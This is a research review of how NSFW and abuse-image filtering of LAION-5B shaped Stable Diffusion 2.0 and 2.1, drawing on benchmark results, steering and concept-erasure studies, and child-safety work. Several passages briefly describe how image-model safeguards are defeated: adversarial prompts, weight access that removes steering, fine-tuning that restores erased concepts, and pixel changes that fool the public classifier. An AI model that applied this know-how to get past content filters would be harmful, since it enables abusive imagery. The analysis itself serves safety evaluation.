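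Punsafe correlated only weakly with the scores for hateful speech (0.227, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), targeted speech (0.215) and aggressive speech (0.076). About 6% of the images with a punsafe score of 0.5 or more had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the images below 0.5. Since images below 0.5 make up about 97% of the index, more than half of the hateful captions belong to images that would pass the filter. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the picture itself was inoffensive.

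Birhane and colleagues also compared the English part of LAION-5B with the earlier LAION-400M. Captions that a language classifier rated as probably hateful, targeted or aggressive made up 0.344% of the larger collection and 0.298% of the smaller one. They suggest that LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web archive as the collection grew, and note that it had loosened its requirement that captions match their images. The language classifier makes mistakes, and they didn't check whether it works equally well on all varieties of English.

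Their objection to fixed thresholds applies to Stable Diffusion 2. Any cut-off implies that some amount of unsafe material is acceptable, and the right amount depends on the model's purpose. A model for illustrating children's stories needs a stricter filter than one for stock photographs. They want dataset makers to publish raw scores along with an evaluation of what each threshold removes. LAION published the scores, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation of what the 0.1 and 0.98 thresholds remove.

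The punsafe score also doesn't cover violence, which LAION relied on Q16 to detect. Schuhmann and colleagues list weapons, murder, terror and racism among the most frequent themes in the images that Q16 flagged. Q16 can also flag Halloween costumes, zombies and comics. The Stable Diffusion 2 model cards describe no filter based on Q16, so a photograph of a massacre could enter the training set if it had a low punsafe score and passed the aesthetic filter.

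The classifier is also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. Pixel changes too small for a viewer to see can greatly alter a neural classifier's output, and because this classifier is public, an adversary can check whether a change has worked. Evasion probably mattered little for LAION-5B, because the people who put those images online had no punsafe score to evade. It matters more for developers who use the same classifier on newer web images.

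### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies harm on online platforms. The research team examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected entries.

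The team searched for abuse images by submitting web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel explained that the service allowed only about five queries a second, which was too slow for checking billions of images. The team therefore began with images that had the highest punsafe scores from LAION's classifier and images with suspicious captions, then extended the search to images that resembled confirmed cases. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view abuse content themselves, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible.

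Most of the abuse images they found had punsafe scores above 0.9, Thiel told Hendrix. A search that starts with the highest scores will find most of its matches there, so this result alone is weak evidence about abuse images with low scores. LAION's later work is better evidence. It had already computed exact fingerprints for the images in the whole index, and in 2024 it compared them with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material. LAION reported that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99.

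LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. Thiel pointed out that about 30% of the links his team checked were dead, and guessed that the true number was two to five times what they had found. LAION, however, calls 2,236 an upper bound and says estimates of many thousands are wrong.

But LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images that its partners already knew about and whose files matched exactly. Resizing or recompressing an image changes its exact fingerprint, and an abuse image that nobody has reported has no fingerprint on any list. Many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024, as LAION says, but more of them would have worked in 2022, when Stability AI assembled its training data.

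If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have compared the old and new versions of the index to obtain a list of them. LAION therefore removed them along with tens of millions of other entries. The milder version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out the roughly 65 million entries with a score above 0.95 and a suspicious caption. The stricter version leaves out every entry with a score above 0.45. LAION chose that threshold by looking at samples and says it eliminates most NSFW images. LAION also deleted links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

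After the Stanford report, Stability AI pointed out that it had trained version 2.0 on a subset with less unsafe content, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The scores support this, since a threshold of 0.1 would have removed nearly all the known abuse images, and even 0.98 would have removed most of them.

LAION gives 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches, but in its own log of the work it also recorded 92 suspected images from Thiel that scored below that. The looser threshold of 0.98 would let through images at any of these scores. The aesthetic filter, the language of the caption or a dead link could still have kept them out of version 2.1, and no public record shows whether any got in.

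Removing known abuse images still leaves a model able to combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography, as Mostaque had feared. Thiel attributed the early models' ability to produce abuse images partly to this combination. Neither threshold removes many ordinary pictures of children, so the version 2 filter could prevent the combination only by excluding adult sexual images. At 0.98, it admitted sexual images that LAION's classifier had scored as high as 0.97.

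## Prompt tests of the released models

Several research groups have tested whether Stable Diffusion learns from sexual images in its training set. They give different versions of the model the same prompts and count the images that an automatic classifier flags. On the test that most of them use, 2.1 has no more flagged images than 2.0, although Stability AI raised the filter threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 for 2.1.

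### The I2P benchmark

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built this test, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), from prompts that real people had typed. They chose 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they searched Lexica, an online collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, and took the prompts from up to 250 of the best matches. That left 4,703 distinct prompts. A program that rates the toxicity of text flagged only 1.5% of them, so a service that blocks offensive words would let nearly all of them through.

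To test a model, researchers generate ten images for each prompt and run two classifiers on every image. The first, Q16, detects many kinds of offensive content. Its developers trained it on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral. Because those photographs include almost no nudity, researchers also use NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, but they count only its detections of genitalia. An image counts as inappropriate if either classifier flags it, and the result is the share of images flagged.

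Q16 also flags many harmless pictures. To estimate how many, Schramowski and colleagues steered the model away from offensive content as strongly as they could, using a method described below. The classifiers still flagged 9% of the images from version 1.4 and 10% of those from 2.0, and the team assumed that most of these were false positives. If the classifiers flag 10% of harmless images, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 33%. But the 10% is uncertain, since some of the flagged images may really have been offensive.

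The choice of prompts also biases the comparison against version 1. A prompt entered the collection because an early version of Stable Diffusion had generated an image from it that resembled one of the keywords. Another model, even one trained on unfiltered data, would probably produce fewer such images from some of those prompts.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. For sexual prompts, Schramowski and colleagues flagged 35% of the images from version 1.4. Some of the same researchers later ran the same protocol on the same model and flagged 29%. That gap is as large as the difference between 1.4 and 2.0 in either paper, so only comparisons within a single paper are useful.

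### From version 1.4 to 2.0

Version 1.4 had no NSFW filter, and 2.0 had the strict one. Schramowski and colleagues measured both:

| Prompts | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 29% |
| Hate | 40% | 44% |
| Harassment | 34% | 40% |
| Violence | 43% | 44% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 40% |
| Shocking | 52% | 51% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 37% |
| All I2P prompts | 39% | 40% |
| A nationality plus "body" (nudity only) | 36% | 12% |

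Only the rate for the sexual category fell clearly, by six points, as expected from a filter that ignores violence and hatred. But the harassment rate rose by the same amount. The NSFW filter is unlikely to have caused that rise, so other differences between the two models can evidently change these rates just as much.

The last row comes from a separate test. The team combined the word "body" with a nationality in prompts covering 50 countries, generated 100 images for each, and checked them for nudity using only NudeNet. Such a prompt could reasonably produce an anatomical chart, a comparison of average builds or a flag. Version 1.4 produced nudity in more than a third of the images, and in over 75% when the prompt named Japan. Version 2.0 produced it in 12%.

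The training data explains much of this, because the mix of images matching a phrase determines what the model draws when the user leaves the choice open. Schramowski and colleagues searched the English part of LAION-5B for the 100 images closest to each phrase. For Japan, 90% of them were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

Filtering reduces the share of nudes among the images matching a phrase most when those images are varied. Suppose a filter removes 95% of nudes and 10% of everything else. If 22% of the images matching a phrase are nudes, the share falls to 1.5%. If 98% are nudes, as for a phrase that explicitly asks for one, the filter discards most of the matching images, but 73% of the remainder are still nudes. The model then has fewer examples, but can still learn from them to associate the phrase with nudity. A strict filter can therefore be much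 better at preventing unwanted nudity than at stopping users who ask for it.

The two tests also use different measures, which probably accounts for part of the contrast. The "body" test counts only nudity, while the I2P rate includes everything Q16 flags. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) used NudeNet alone on I2P, with one image per prompt, and counted breasts and other exposed parts as well as genitalia. It found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from 2.0, a fall of 48%. That is closer to the 67% fall in the "body" test than to the 17% fall in the I2P rate for sexual prompts.

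### The I2P rate after Stability AI loosened the filter

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, ran I2P on eleven image models, including the 512-pixel versions of 2.0 and 2.1. With and without steering, this took more than 1.5 million images. The results without steering were:

| Version | NSFW threshold | Sexual prompts | All I2P prompts |
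|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 29% | 38% |
| 1.5 | None | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 23% | 36% |
| 2.1 | 0.1, then 0.98 | 22% | 35% |

The looser filter did not raise the rate. The rate fell by one point between 2.0 and 2.1, but chance could produce a difference of that size because the sexual category has at most 1,000 prompts. Brack and colleagues also estimated that if someone tried 25 sexual prompts, the classifiers would flag on average 87% of the worst batch of pictures with version 1.4, and 86% with 2.0 or 2.1. So with every version, some prompts lead to flagged images almost every time.

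Even the six-point fall from 1.4 to 2.0 may have had little to do with the filter. MultiFusion, which combines the image generator of version 1.4 with a more capable text encoder, scored 22% on sexual prompts, the same as 2.1, although the generator's training data was unfiltered. Another model, which differs from 1.4 only in its text encoder, scored 27%. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, which could explain most of the improvement.

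Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share an encoder, so the flat rate between them needs a different explanation. Two papers on concept erasure help because they list NudeNet's detections by body part, though neither tested 2.0. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used all the I2P prompts. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used only those with a nudity level above 70 in the benchmark's annotations.

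| Detections | Xiong: 1.4 | Xiong: 2.1 | Chen: 1.4 | Chen: 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 267 | 133 | 116 | 29 |
| Genitalia | 26 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Buttocks | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Male chests | 43 | 43 | 25 | 18 |
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 387 | 315 | 208 | 130 |
| Sum | 751 | 515 | 385 | 197 |

(Chen and colleagues print a total of 376 for version 1.4, but their figures for the separate parts add up to 385.)

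The rate probably stayed flat mainly because of how it was measured. The I2P protocol counts only genitalia as nudity, and Xiong and colleagues found 26 instances in at least 4,703 pictures from version 1.4. Even if all 26 came from sexual prompts, and there were only 500 such prompts, they would account for about 5% of the pictures in that category. Brack and colleagues flagged 29%. They may have set NudeNet to be more sensitive, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Most of the flags must therefore come from Q16, which was trained on almost no nudity and was not designed to measure it.

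A change in partial nudity between 2.0 and 2.1 could therefore go largely unnoticed. The protocol is designed to allow provocative pictures without visible genitalia, the kind one would expect among images scoring between 0.1 and 0.98. Counts of exposed body parts weakly suggest such a change. Version 2.0 had 48% fewer than 1.4 in the test by Gandikota and colleagues, while 2.1 had 31% fewer in the test by Xiong and colleagues. But the first team counted images and the second counted body parts, so the difference could easily come from the method.

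The threshold of 0.98 still removes the images that the classifier rates most likely to be unsafe. A filter that removes the most explicit images and keeps milder ones should reduce genitalia most and bellies least, which matches the figures from Xiong and colleagues. Between 1.4 and 2.1, counts of genitalia fell by 77%, female breasts by 50%, and bellies by 8%. However, version 2.1 inherited the weights of 2.0, so 2.0's strict filter may account for much of the drop.

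Most of the images Stability AI readmitted were probably harmless. On the rough correction given earlier, only about 29% of images with a score of 0.9 are sexual, and the share is far smaller at lower scores. If so, 2.1 would have learned more from the readmitted images about clothed people than about naked ones. This could even lower the rate of nudity for an ambiguous prompt, because more of the matching training images would be ordinary photographs.

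Finally, the model kept training, mostly on images that would also have passed the strict filter. Q16 might be less likely to classify better-drawn bodies as disturbing. The rate for all I2P prompts fell by one point, which suggests a small general effect, though this difference could be due to chance too.

These explanations are compatible, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. A direct test would be to run 2.0 and 2.1 on the same prompts with the same random starting noise, and publish NudeNet's counts for each body part. This would take little compute. Until someone does it, the I2P results support only the conclusion that loosening the filter did not cause a large increase in flagged images for this set of prompts. They don't show whether 2.1 generates more partial nudity than 2.0.

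### Version 2.1 as the "filtered" model

Papers on concept erasure usually compare their edited models with a model trained on filtered data, and many use Stable Diffusion 2.1. Xiong and colleagues label it "Filtered" in their results. Chen and colleagues describe it as retrained on filtered data, and conclude from its 197 detections that simple filtering is insufficient.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a poor test of strict filtering, because the last phase of its training used the loose threshold. Version 2.0 is a better test. Gandikota and colleagues tested 2.0 in 2023 and noted that 2.1 "filters less aggressively", but the later comparisons don't make this distinction.

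If 2.1 draws more nudity than 2.0, the mistake leads these papers to understate what a strict filter can do. The broader claim holds either way, because 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts. But it applies only to these two filters, both of which miss some sexual images, so it does not show that a model would draw nudity if its developer had removed every such image.

The totals also include armpits, bellies and feet, which could all appear in a beach photograph and make up more than half of the detections from version 1.4 in both papers. In the smaller test, the count for feet rose from 31 to 46 between 1.4 and 2.1. When only female breasts and genitalia are counted, detections fell by 53% between the two versions in the figures from Xiong and colleagues and by 77% in those from Chen and colleagues, compared with 31% and 49% for the totals. Papers that report the total therefore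 understate the filtered model's improvement on the content that people worry about.

The smaller test is biased in the other direction. The benchmark's nudity levels are based on version 1.4's output, so the prompts with levels above 70 are the ones on which that model did worst. Almost any other model would look better on them, which may be why 2.1 shows the larger improvement on this test.

The erased models still do much better than 2.1 on these tests. Chen and colleagues reduced version 1.4's total to 22 detections, and Xiong and colleagues reduced it to one. Both teams started from 1.4, whose developers had not filtered its training data, and aimed their edits specifically at nudity. Exact rankings are unreliable, since an erasure method called MACE left 29 detections in one paper and 123 in the other. Fine-tuning can also bring erased content back, and none of these prompt tests measure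 that.

Xiong and colleagues tested the general quality of the models with 30,000 captions from COCO. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower for a closer match, was 14.04 for version 1.4 and 14.87 for 2.1. The pictures from 2.1 matched their captions slightly better than those from 1.4. On everyday scenes, 2.1 therefore shows little sign of lasting damage from the filter, but this comparison does not measure how badly 2.0 drew people.

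### Other prompts, artists' names and SDXL

I2P covers only one kind of user. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,334 prompts from five sources, including I2P and the web forum 4chan, where most of the prompts used explicit sexual words. They generated ten images per prompt with versions 1.5 and 2.1 and the larger SDXL. The share of unsafe images was 20.9% for version 1.5, 14.4% for 2.1 and 11.3% for SDXL.

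Wu and colleagues scored the images with Stable Diffusion's own output safety checker, which Schramowski and colleagues had rejected because it produced many false positives. To justify the choice, two of them labelled a sample by hand and kept the 1,992 images on which they agreed, 295 of them unsafe. The checker classified 80.22% of these correctly, while labelling every image safe would have been correct for about 85%.

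The checker's errors can be worked out a little further. It made 394 mistakes. If it correctly flagged $c$ of the 295 unsafe images, it missed $295 - c$, and the remaining mistakes were false positives:

$$394 - (295 - c) = 99 + c$$

The checker flagged 99 more harmless images than unsafe ones, whatever the value of $c$. It flagged about 255 images in the whole sample, so $c$ is at most about 78, or roughly a quarter of the unsafe images.

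The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence. The order of the three models is more credible because a second classifier gave the same order on the sample, with 16.3%, 12.4% and 10.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to training-data filtering, but 2.1 also had a new encoder, and Stability AI did not disclose SDXL's training data. Wu and colleagues did not test 2.0, so their results don't show the effect of the threshold change.

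Their case studies are more informative about what 2.1 learned. When prompts contained explicit sexual words, version 1.5 generated sexual images, 2.1 generated fewer, and SDXL generated none. When prompts named artists known for nudes, both 1.5 and 2.1 generated naked women, even if the rest of the prompt specified a different style. When one user added a request for clothes, version 1.5 generated none, and 2.1 generated clothes that left the breasts or genitals uncovered.

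These results complicate the idea that filtering works best when the user has not asked for nudity, since none of the artist prompts mentioned it. But if most of an artist's pictures online are nudes, the artist's name is a narrow request, so filtering would leave the mix of matching images much as it was. LAION's classifier may also have let many painted nudes through. It was trained on examples in which ordinary drawings counted as safe, so a painted nude could well get a lower unsafe score than a photographed one. Nobody seems to have checked this for these artists.

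The case studies are biased toward SDXL because Wu and colleagues selected only prompts for which at least half of the images from 1.5 were unsafe and fewer than half of those from SDXL were. They also found that SDXL often avoided unsafe content by leaving out part of what the prompt requested. Its images only partly matched 19 of the 21 prompts with explicit words, but plausibly matched all 29 prompts with artists' names or other indirect hints.

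SDXL's low score is surprising if, as Kamachee and colleagues suggest, Stability AI had resumed training on sexual content by then. The score may reflect changes unrelated to the training data, and it applies only to the base model, which users later adapted widely for sexual content. In the other categories, such as violent and disturbing images, the authors judged all three versions about equally unsafe.

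Wu and colleagues also measured how often the models draw women. Leu and colleagues had found that LAION's classifier wrongly flags far more photographs of women than of men, so a filtered model might draw fewer women. For ten prompts that describe a person by a trait, such as "emotional" or "poor", the published shares of women average 49% for version 1.5, 36% for 2.1 and 48% for SDXL. The share changed most for "emotional", from 87% in 1.5 to less than 20% in 2.1. For ten occupations, the average fell from 38% in 1.5 to 34% in 2.1 and 31% in SDXL.

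The dip in 2.1 is what we would expect from the classifier's bias, but it is weak evidence because the test used only ten prompts and the new encoder could also have changed how the model interprets words like "emotional". Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 would rule out the encoder as an explanation. If the strict filter removed many images of women, 2.0 should generate fewer women than 2.1.

Other stereotypes grew stronger or shifted to a different group. In pictures of the ten occupations, the more common gender made up 92% of people on average in 1.5, 96% in 2.1 and 99% in SDXL. White people made up 55% of chief executives in 1.5, 91% in 2.1 and 60% in SDXL. In all three versions, negative descriptions such as "thug" and "terrorist" produced almost exclusively non-white people, and for some of these descriptions Asian people became the dominant group in SDXL. An NSFW filter has no obvious way to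 correct such associations, and it may strengthen them if it removes images of some groups more than others.

### Steering a model away from what it has learned

Schramowski and colleagues argue against removing all offensive content from the training data. They want the model to learn what such content looks like so that the model can avoid it while generating a picture.

Their method builds on the way Stable Diffusion normally follows a prompt. At each step, the U-Net estimates the noise twice, once without any text ($\epsilon_0$) and once with the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$). The program then exaggerates the difference by a factor $g$, often about 7.5:

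$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0)$$

To apply a negative prompt, the program replaces $\epsilon_0$ in this formula with an estimate for a text that describes what the picture should not contain, so each step moves towards the prompt and away from that text. This is easy to do, but it often changes the whole picture.

Safe latent diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, keeps both of the usual estimates and adds a third, $\epsilon_s$, for a fixed list of unwanted subjects such as nudity and violence:

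$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + g\,\big(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0 - \mu\,(\epsilon_s - \epsilon_0)\big)$$

The factor $\mu$ is zero wherever the picture is not moving towards the unwanted subjects, so most of a picture without those subjects stays unchanged. Elsewhere, it steers the picture away from them. This steering begins after 15 steps in the mildest setting, when the layout is largely fixed, and from the start in the strongest.

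On sexual prompts, steering reduced the rate for version 1.4 from 35% to 23% at the mildest setting and to 6% at the strongest. A negative prompt reduced it to 12%. In the "body" test, steering reduced the rate from 36% to 9%. By these measures, steering an unfiltered model worked better than filtering alone. How much steering reduces picture quality is uncertain. Schramowski and colleagues measured a Fréchet distance of 14.43 without steering and 18.76 at the strongest setting, while Gandikota and colleagues measured 25.29 at that setting. When Schramowski and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, people rated the steered picture as equal or better in about 63% of judgements.

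Brack and colleagues repeated the comparison with a related steering method called SEGA. The figures are for sexual prompts:

| Version | No steering | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 2.1 | 22% | 5% | 3% |

They conclude there can be "value in reflecting the world's ugliness" during training. They also point out that people disagree about what is inappropriate. An artist and a young child need different limits, and those limits change over time. A developer can adjust a steering text in seconds, but would have to train a new model to change a data filter.

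That flexibility is a real advantage, but the results give less support to the claim that a model must first learn unsafe content. SEGA reduced the rate by about 83% in both 1.4 and 2.0, and 2.0 ended slightly lower. If filtering had removed knowledge the model needs for steering, 2.0 should have been harder to steer. Schramowski and colleagues likewise found that combining filtering and steering gave the lowest rates for nudity, with 6% in the "body" test.

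A defender of their argument could reply that 2.0 still had the concept of nudity, and that Stability AI had not filtered its text encoder's training data. A model that had never seen a sexual image might be harder to steer, but it would also have much less to avoid. Steering could still matter for subjects such as weapons or blood, which a developer cannot sensibly remove because a model also needs them for harmless pictures.

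The more serious objection, which Gandikota and colleagues note, is that a user who has the model's weights can easily get around steering, just as with the output safety checker. Steering happens while the program generates a picture and leaves the weights unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues had seen people do without such protections when they tried Lexica's own image generator, which produced pictures that Stable Diffusion's checker would have withheld. They also acknowledge that someone could reverse their method to make a model generate mainly inappropriate content.

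Steering can fail even when it is turned on. Xiong and colleagues tested 380 prompts that attackers had designed to defeat safeguards. The prompts succeeded 79% of the time against safe latent diffusion, a steering method, but only 4% of the time against a model from which MACE had erased the content.

Gandikota and colleagues proposed a way to build the effect of steering into the model. They trained a copy of version 1.4 to imitate the estimates the original gives when steered away from nudity. The copy avoids nudity without steering, and images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Users cannot simply switch off this behavior, though they can still fine-tune the copy.

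The case for steering is strongest for companies that keep a model on their own servers, because they can apply it to every request. Someone who downloads 2.0 or 2.1 to make sexual images has no reason to leave the steering on.

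## Experiments that remove content before training

Nobody has trained otherwise identical copies of Stable Diffusion 2 at several NSFW thresholds, so the filter's effect has not been measured directly. The obvious obstacle is cost, and researchers have instead trained smaller models on deliberately filtered data. Most of these experiments change only the training images and keep the architecture and settings fixed. But none of them uses the punsafe score or removes only sexual images, so the results apply to Stable Diffusion 2 only by analogy.

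### GLIDE without people

The full version of GLIDE, OpenAI's image model before DALL-E 2, had 3.5 billion parameters, but the company released only a 300-million-parameter version called GLIDE (filtered). Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) write in *GLIDE* that they feared deepfakes and disinformation, so they removed pictures of people, violent images and some hate symbols from the training data. According to OpenAI's model card, about 67 million captioned images remained out of several hundred million. If the original collection held at least 300 million, the filters removed more than three-quarters of it.

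The team wrote prompts to make the filtered model draw people and found no recognisable human in the results. No prompt test of Stable Diffusion 2.0 has shown nearly as complete an absence of nudity.

Nichol and colleagues also found that the filtered model was much worse at combining unusual concepts, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than a model of the same size trained on the full data. That example contains no people, so removing people from the training data can't be the direct cause. The filtered model may have had too few images to learn from. Training a model on 67 million randomly chosen images would have separated the effect of dataset size from the effect of content.

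Some unwanted content also came back from outside the model. When the team paired GLIDE (filtered) with a public program that uses CLIP to steer the picture, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery, because CLIP's own training data was unfiltered. The same program did about as well with another public image model, so the filtered model added little to what people could already make. (LAION later fine-tuned GLIDE (filtered) and showed the change with a prompt about people in the rain.)

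### How OpenAI's filter changed the balance of men and women

OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data but kept images of people. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (OpenAI, 2022) justifies a strict threshold on the grounds that a developer can always teach a model more later, but removing what it has learned is much harder. Mostaque gave the same reason months later. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed were harmless.

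OpenAI checked its filters by training two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on all the data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, though OpenAI gives no figure. It also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men.

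Word counts in the captions confirmed the cause, showing that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the web shows women in more sexualised contexts and that its own classifiers may have been biased. LAION's classifier has such a bias, wrongly flagging more women than men. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, which seems too little to explain why nearly every chief executive in the images was male. Guidance, a technique that strengthens a prompt's influence on the picture, may be part of the explanation, since Nichol and colleagues found that it amplifies biases.

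OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Doubling the training loss for each remaining dog restores the balance. To do this without listing categories by hand, the company trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the odds as a weight:

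$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of 4. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because a perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes and give every remaining image the same weight (0.95 if the filter removed 5%), which would correct nothing. If the filter has removed a large share of the portraits of women, for example, a crude classifier raises the weight of those that are left.

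With the weights, the changes in "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% in either direction. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias. But reweighting can't restore variety, because the model still learns from the same pictures that passed the filter.

Stability AI's model cards describe no such correction. When 2.0's training data had too few images of people, the company loosened its filter instead. OpenAI later loosened its filters for DALL-E 3 too, which gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This was less risky for OpenAI than for Stability AI, because ChatGPT can refuse a request before it reaches DALL-E 3.

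### The combination problem

Image models are useful partly because they can combine things that never appeared together in training. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) show this with handwritten digits in *Pristine Models*. They trained a model on the digits 0 to 4 in thin strokes only and 5 to 9 in both thin and thick strokes, and it could draw a thick 4. In a larger test, they asked for dogs made of materials such as bronze, which were rare in the training pictures of dogs but common in the other pictures. A model trained on all the pictures scored 0.77 for resemblance to reference images, compared with 0.69 for a model trained on dogs alone.

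The same ability creates a risk to children. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images.

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 but kept images of children, because Mostaque did not want an open model to learn both. According to The Decoder, he presented the filter as protection against child abuse, not as censorship of nudity.

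In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse, set out guidelines for companies that build, host or distribute generative models. Thorn (2025) also advises developers to separate child-related content from adult sexual material in training data for images, video and audio. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits to the same separation. After a year of such pledges, Thorn wrote that removing abuse images from training data isn't enough, and that more companies need to guard against models combining child-related and adult sexual content. It also warned that general filters for adult content may miss signs specific to abuse material.

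Storing sexual images and images of children in separate datasets achieves nothing if one model trains on both. One kind has to be left out of that model's training data, as Mostaque argued. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn names training on both as one reason why version 1.5 is a uniquely high risk. Version 2.1 falls between training on both and leaving one out, because its looser threshold readmitted an unknown number of sexual images while images of children stayed in the data.

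### Removing children instead

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed images of children, rather than sexual content, from the training data because "child" is easier to define than sexual conduct. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not try to generate abuse material. Instead, they tested whether a filtered model could still draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless combination of a concept they had removed and one they had kept.

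The study first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. On a sample from CC3M, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions, the best method found 93.9% of the images of children but also flagged 35.0% of the images without any. On a sample from LAION-Face, a collection of LAION images that contain faces, the best method found 92.4% and wrongly flagged 13.3%. That method was too expensive to run on all 34 million LAION-Face images, so the study used a cheaper one that found 87.3%. The study estimated that about 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

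Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection, using the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the combination harder to produce, but not by much. With ordinary prompts, a user would need 12 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success on the CC3M model, and 9 on the LAION-Face model. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

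$$1-(1-r)^n$$

so 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% to 24%. The filter had removed roughly 94% of the children, and the model still drew the combination more than a fifth of the time.

Judges estimated that the children drawn by the filtered models were seven to eight years older than those drawn by the unfiltered ones, an effect the success rate doesn't measure. A detector probably misses teenagers more often than toddlers, in which case the children left in the training images would be older on average, and the model would learn to draw older children.

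Complete removal was better at preventing prompts from producing the content. The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. They tried the character's name and 20 descriptions of it, five times each, and never got a recognisable picture. They then added the character by fine-tuning, so they concluded that filtering offers no protection for open weights. No filter is likely to remove nudity from billions of images as completely as this character was absent from the training data.

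Filtering also affected how the models drew other subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in LAION-Face had children in them. Both filtered models drew older women for the prompt "mother". A standard measure of overall image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so it would not have revealed these effects, and neither would the overall measures in Stability AI's model cards. A filter with fewer false positives fixed some of the problems on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M.

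The team acknowledges that glasses are an imperfect substitute. Adding glasses changes a picture less than changing the pose or removing clothing would, so abuse imagery may be harder for a filtered model to compose. Still, the results make it doubtful that a filter that misses 6% of the images of a subject can stop a model from combining that subject with others.

### How many images a model needs

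A small remainder can be enough because models learn some subjects from surprisingly few pictures. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for the number of training images above which Stable Diffusion starts to reproduce a person's face or an artist's style. They took groups of 400 people or artists, estimated how often each appeared in the training data, generated 1,000 pictures of each, and looked for the point at which the resemblance jumped:

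| Subject | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities' faces | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians' faces | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

For a subject with 20,000 pictures, a filter that removes 95% of them leaves 1,000, which is above every figure in the table.

Verma and colleagues attribute the higher thresholds for 2.1 to its text encoder, but their counting method may also have raised them. They counted images in the whole of LAION-5B, while Stability AI trained 2.1 on a subset selected for aesthetic quality and filtered to remove sexual content. The model was therefore trained on fewer pictures of each person than they counted, so its true thresholds may be lower.

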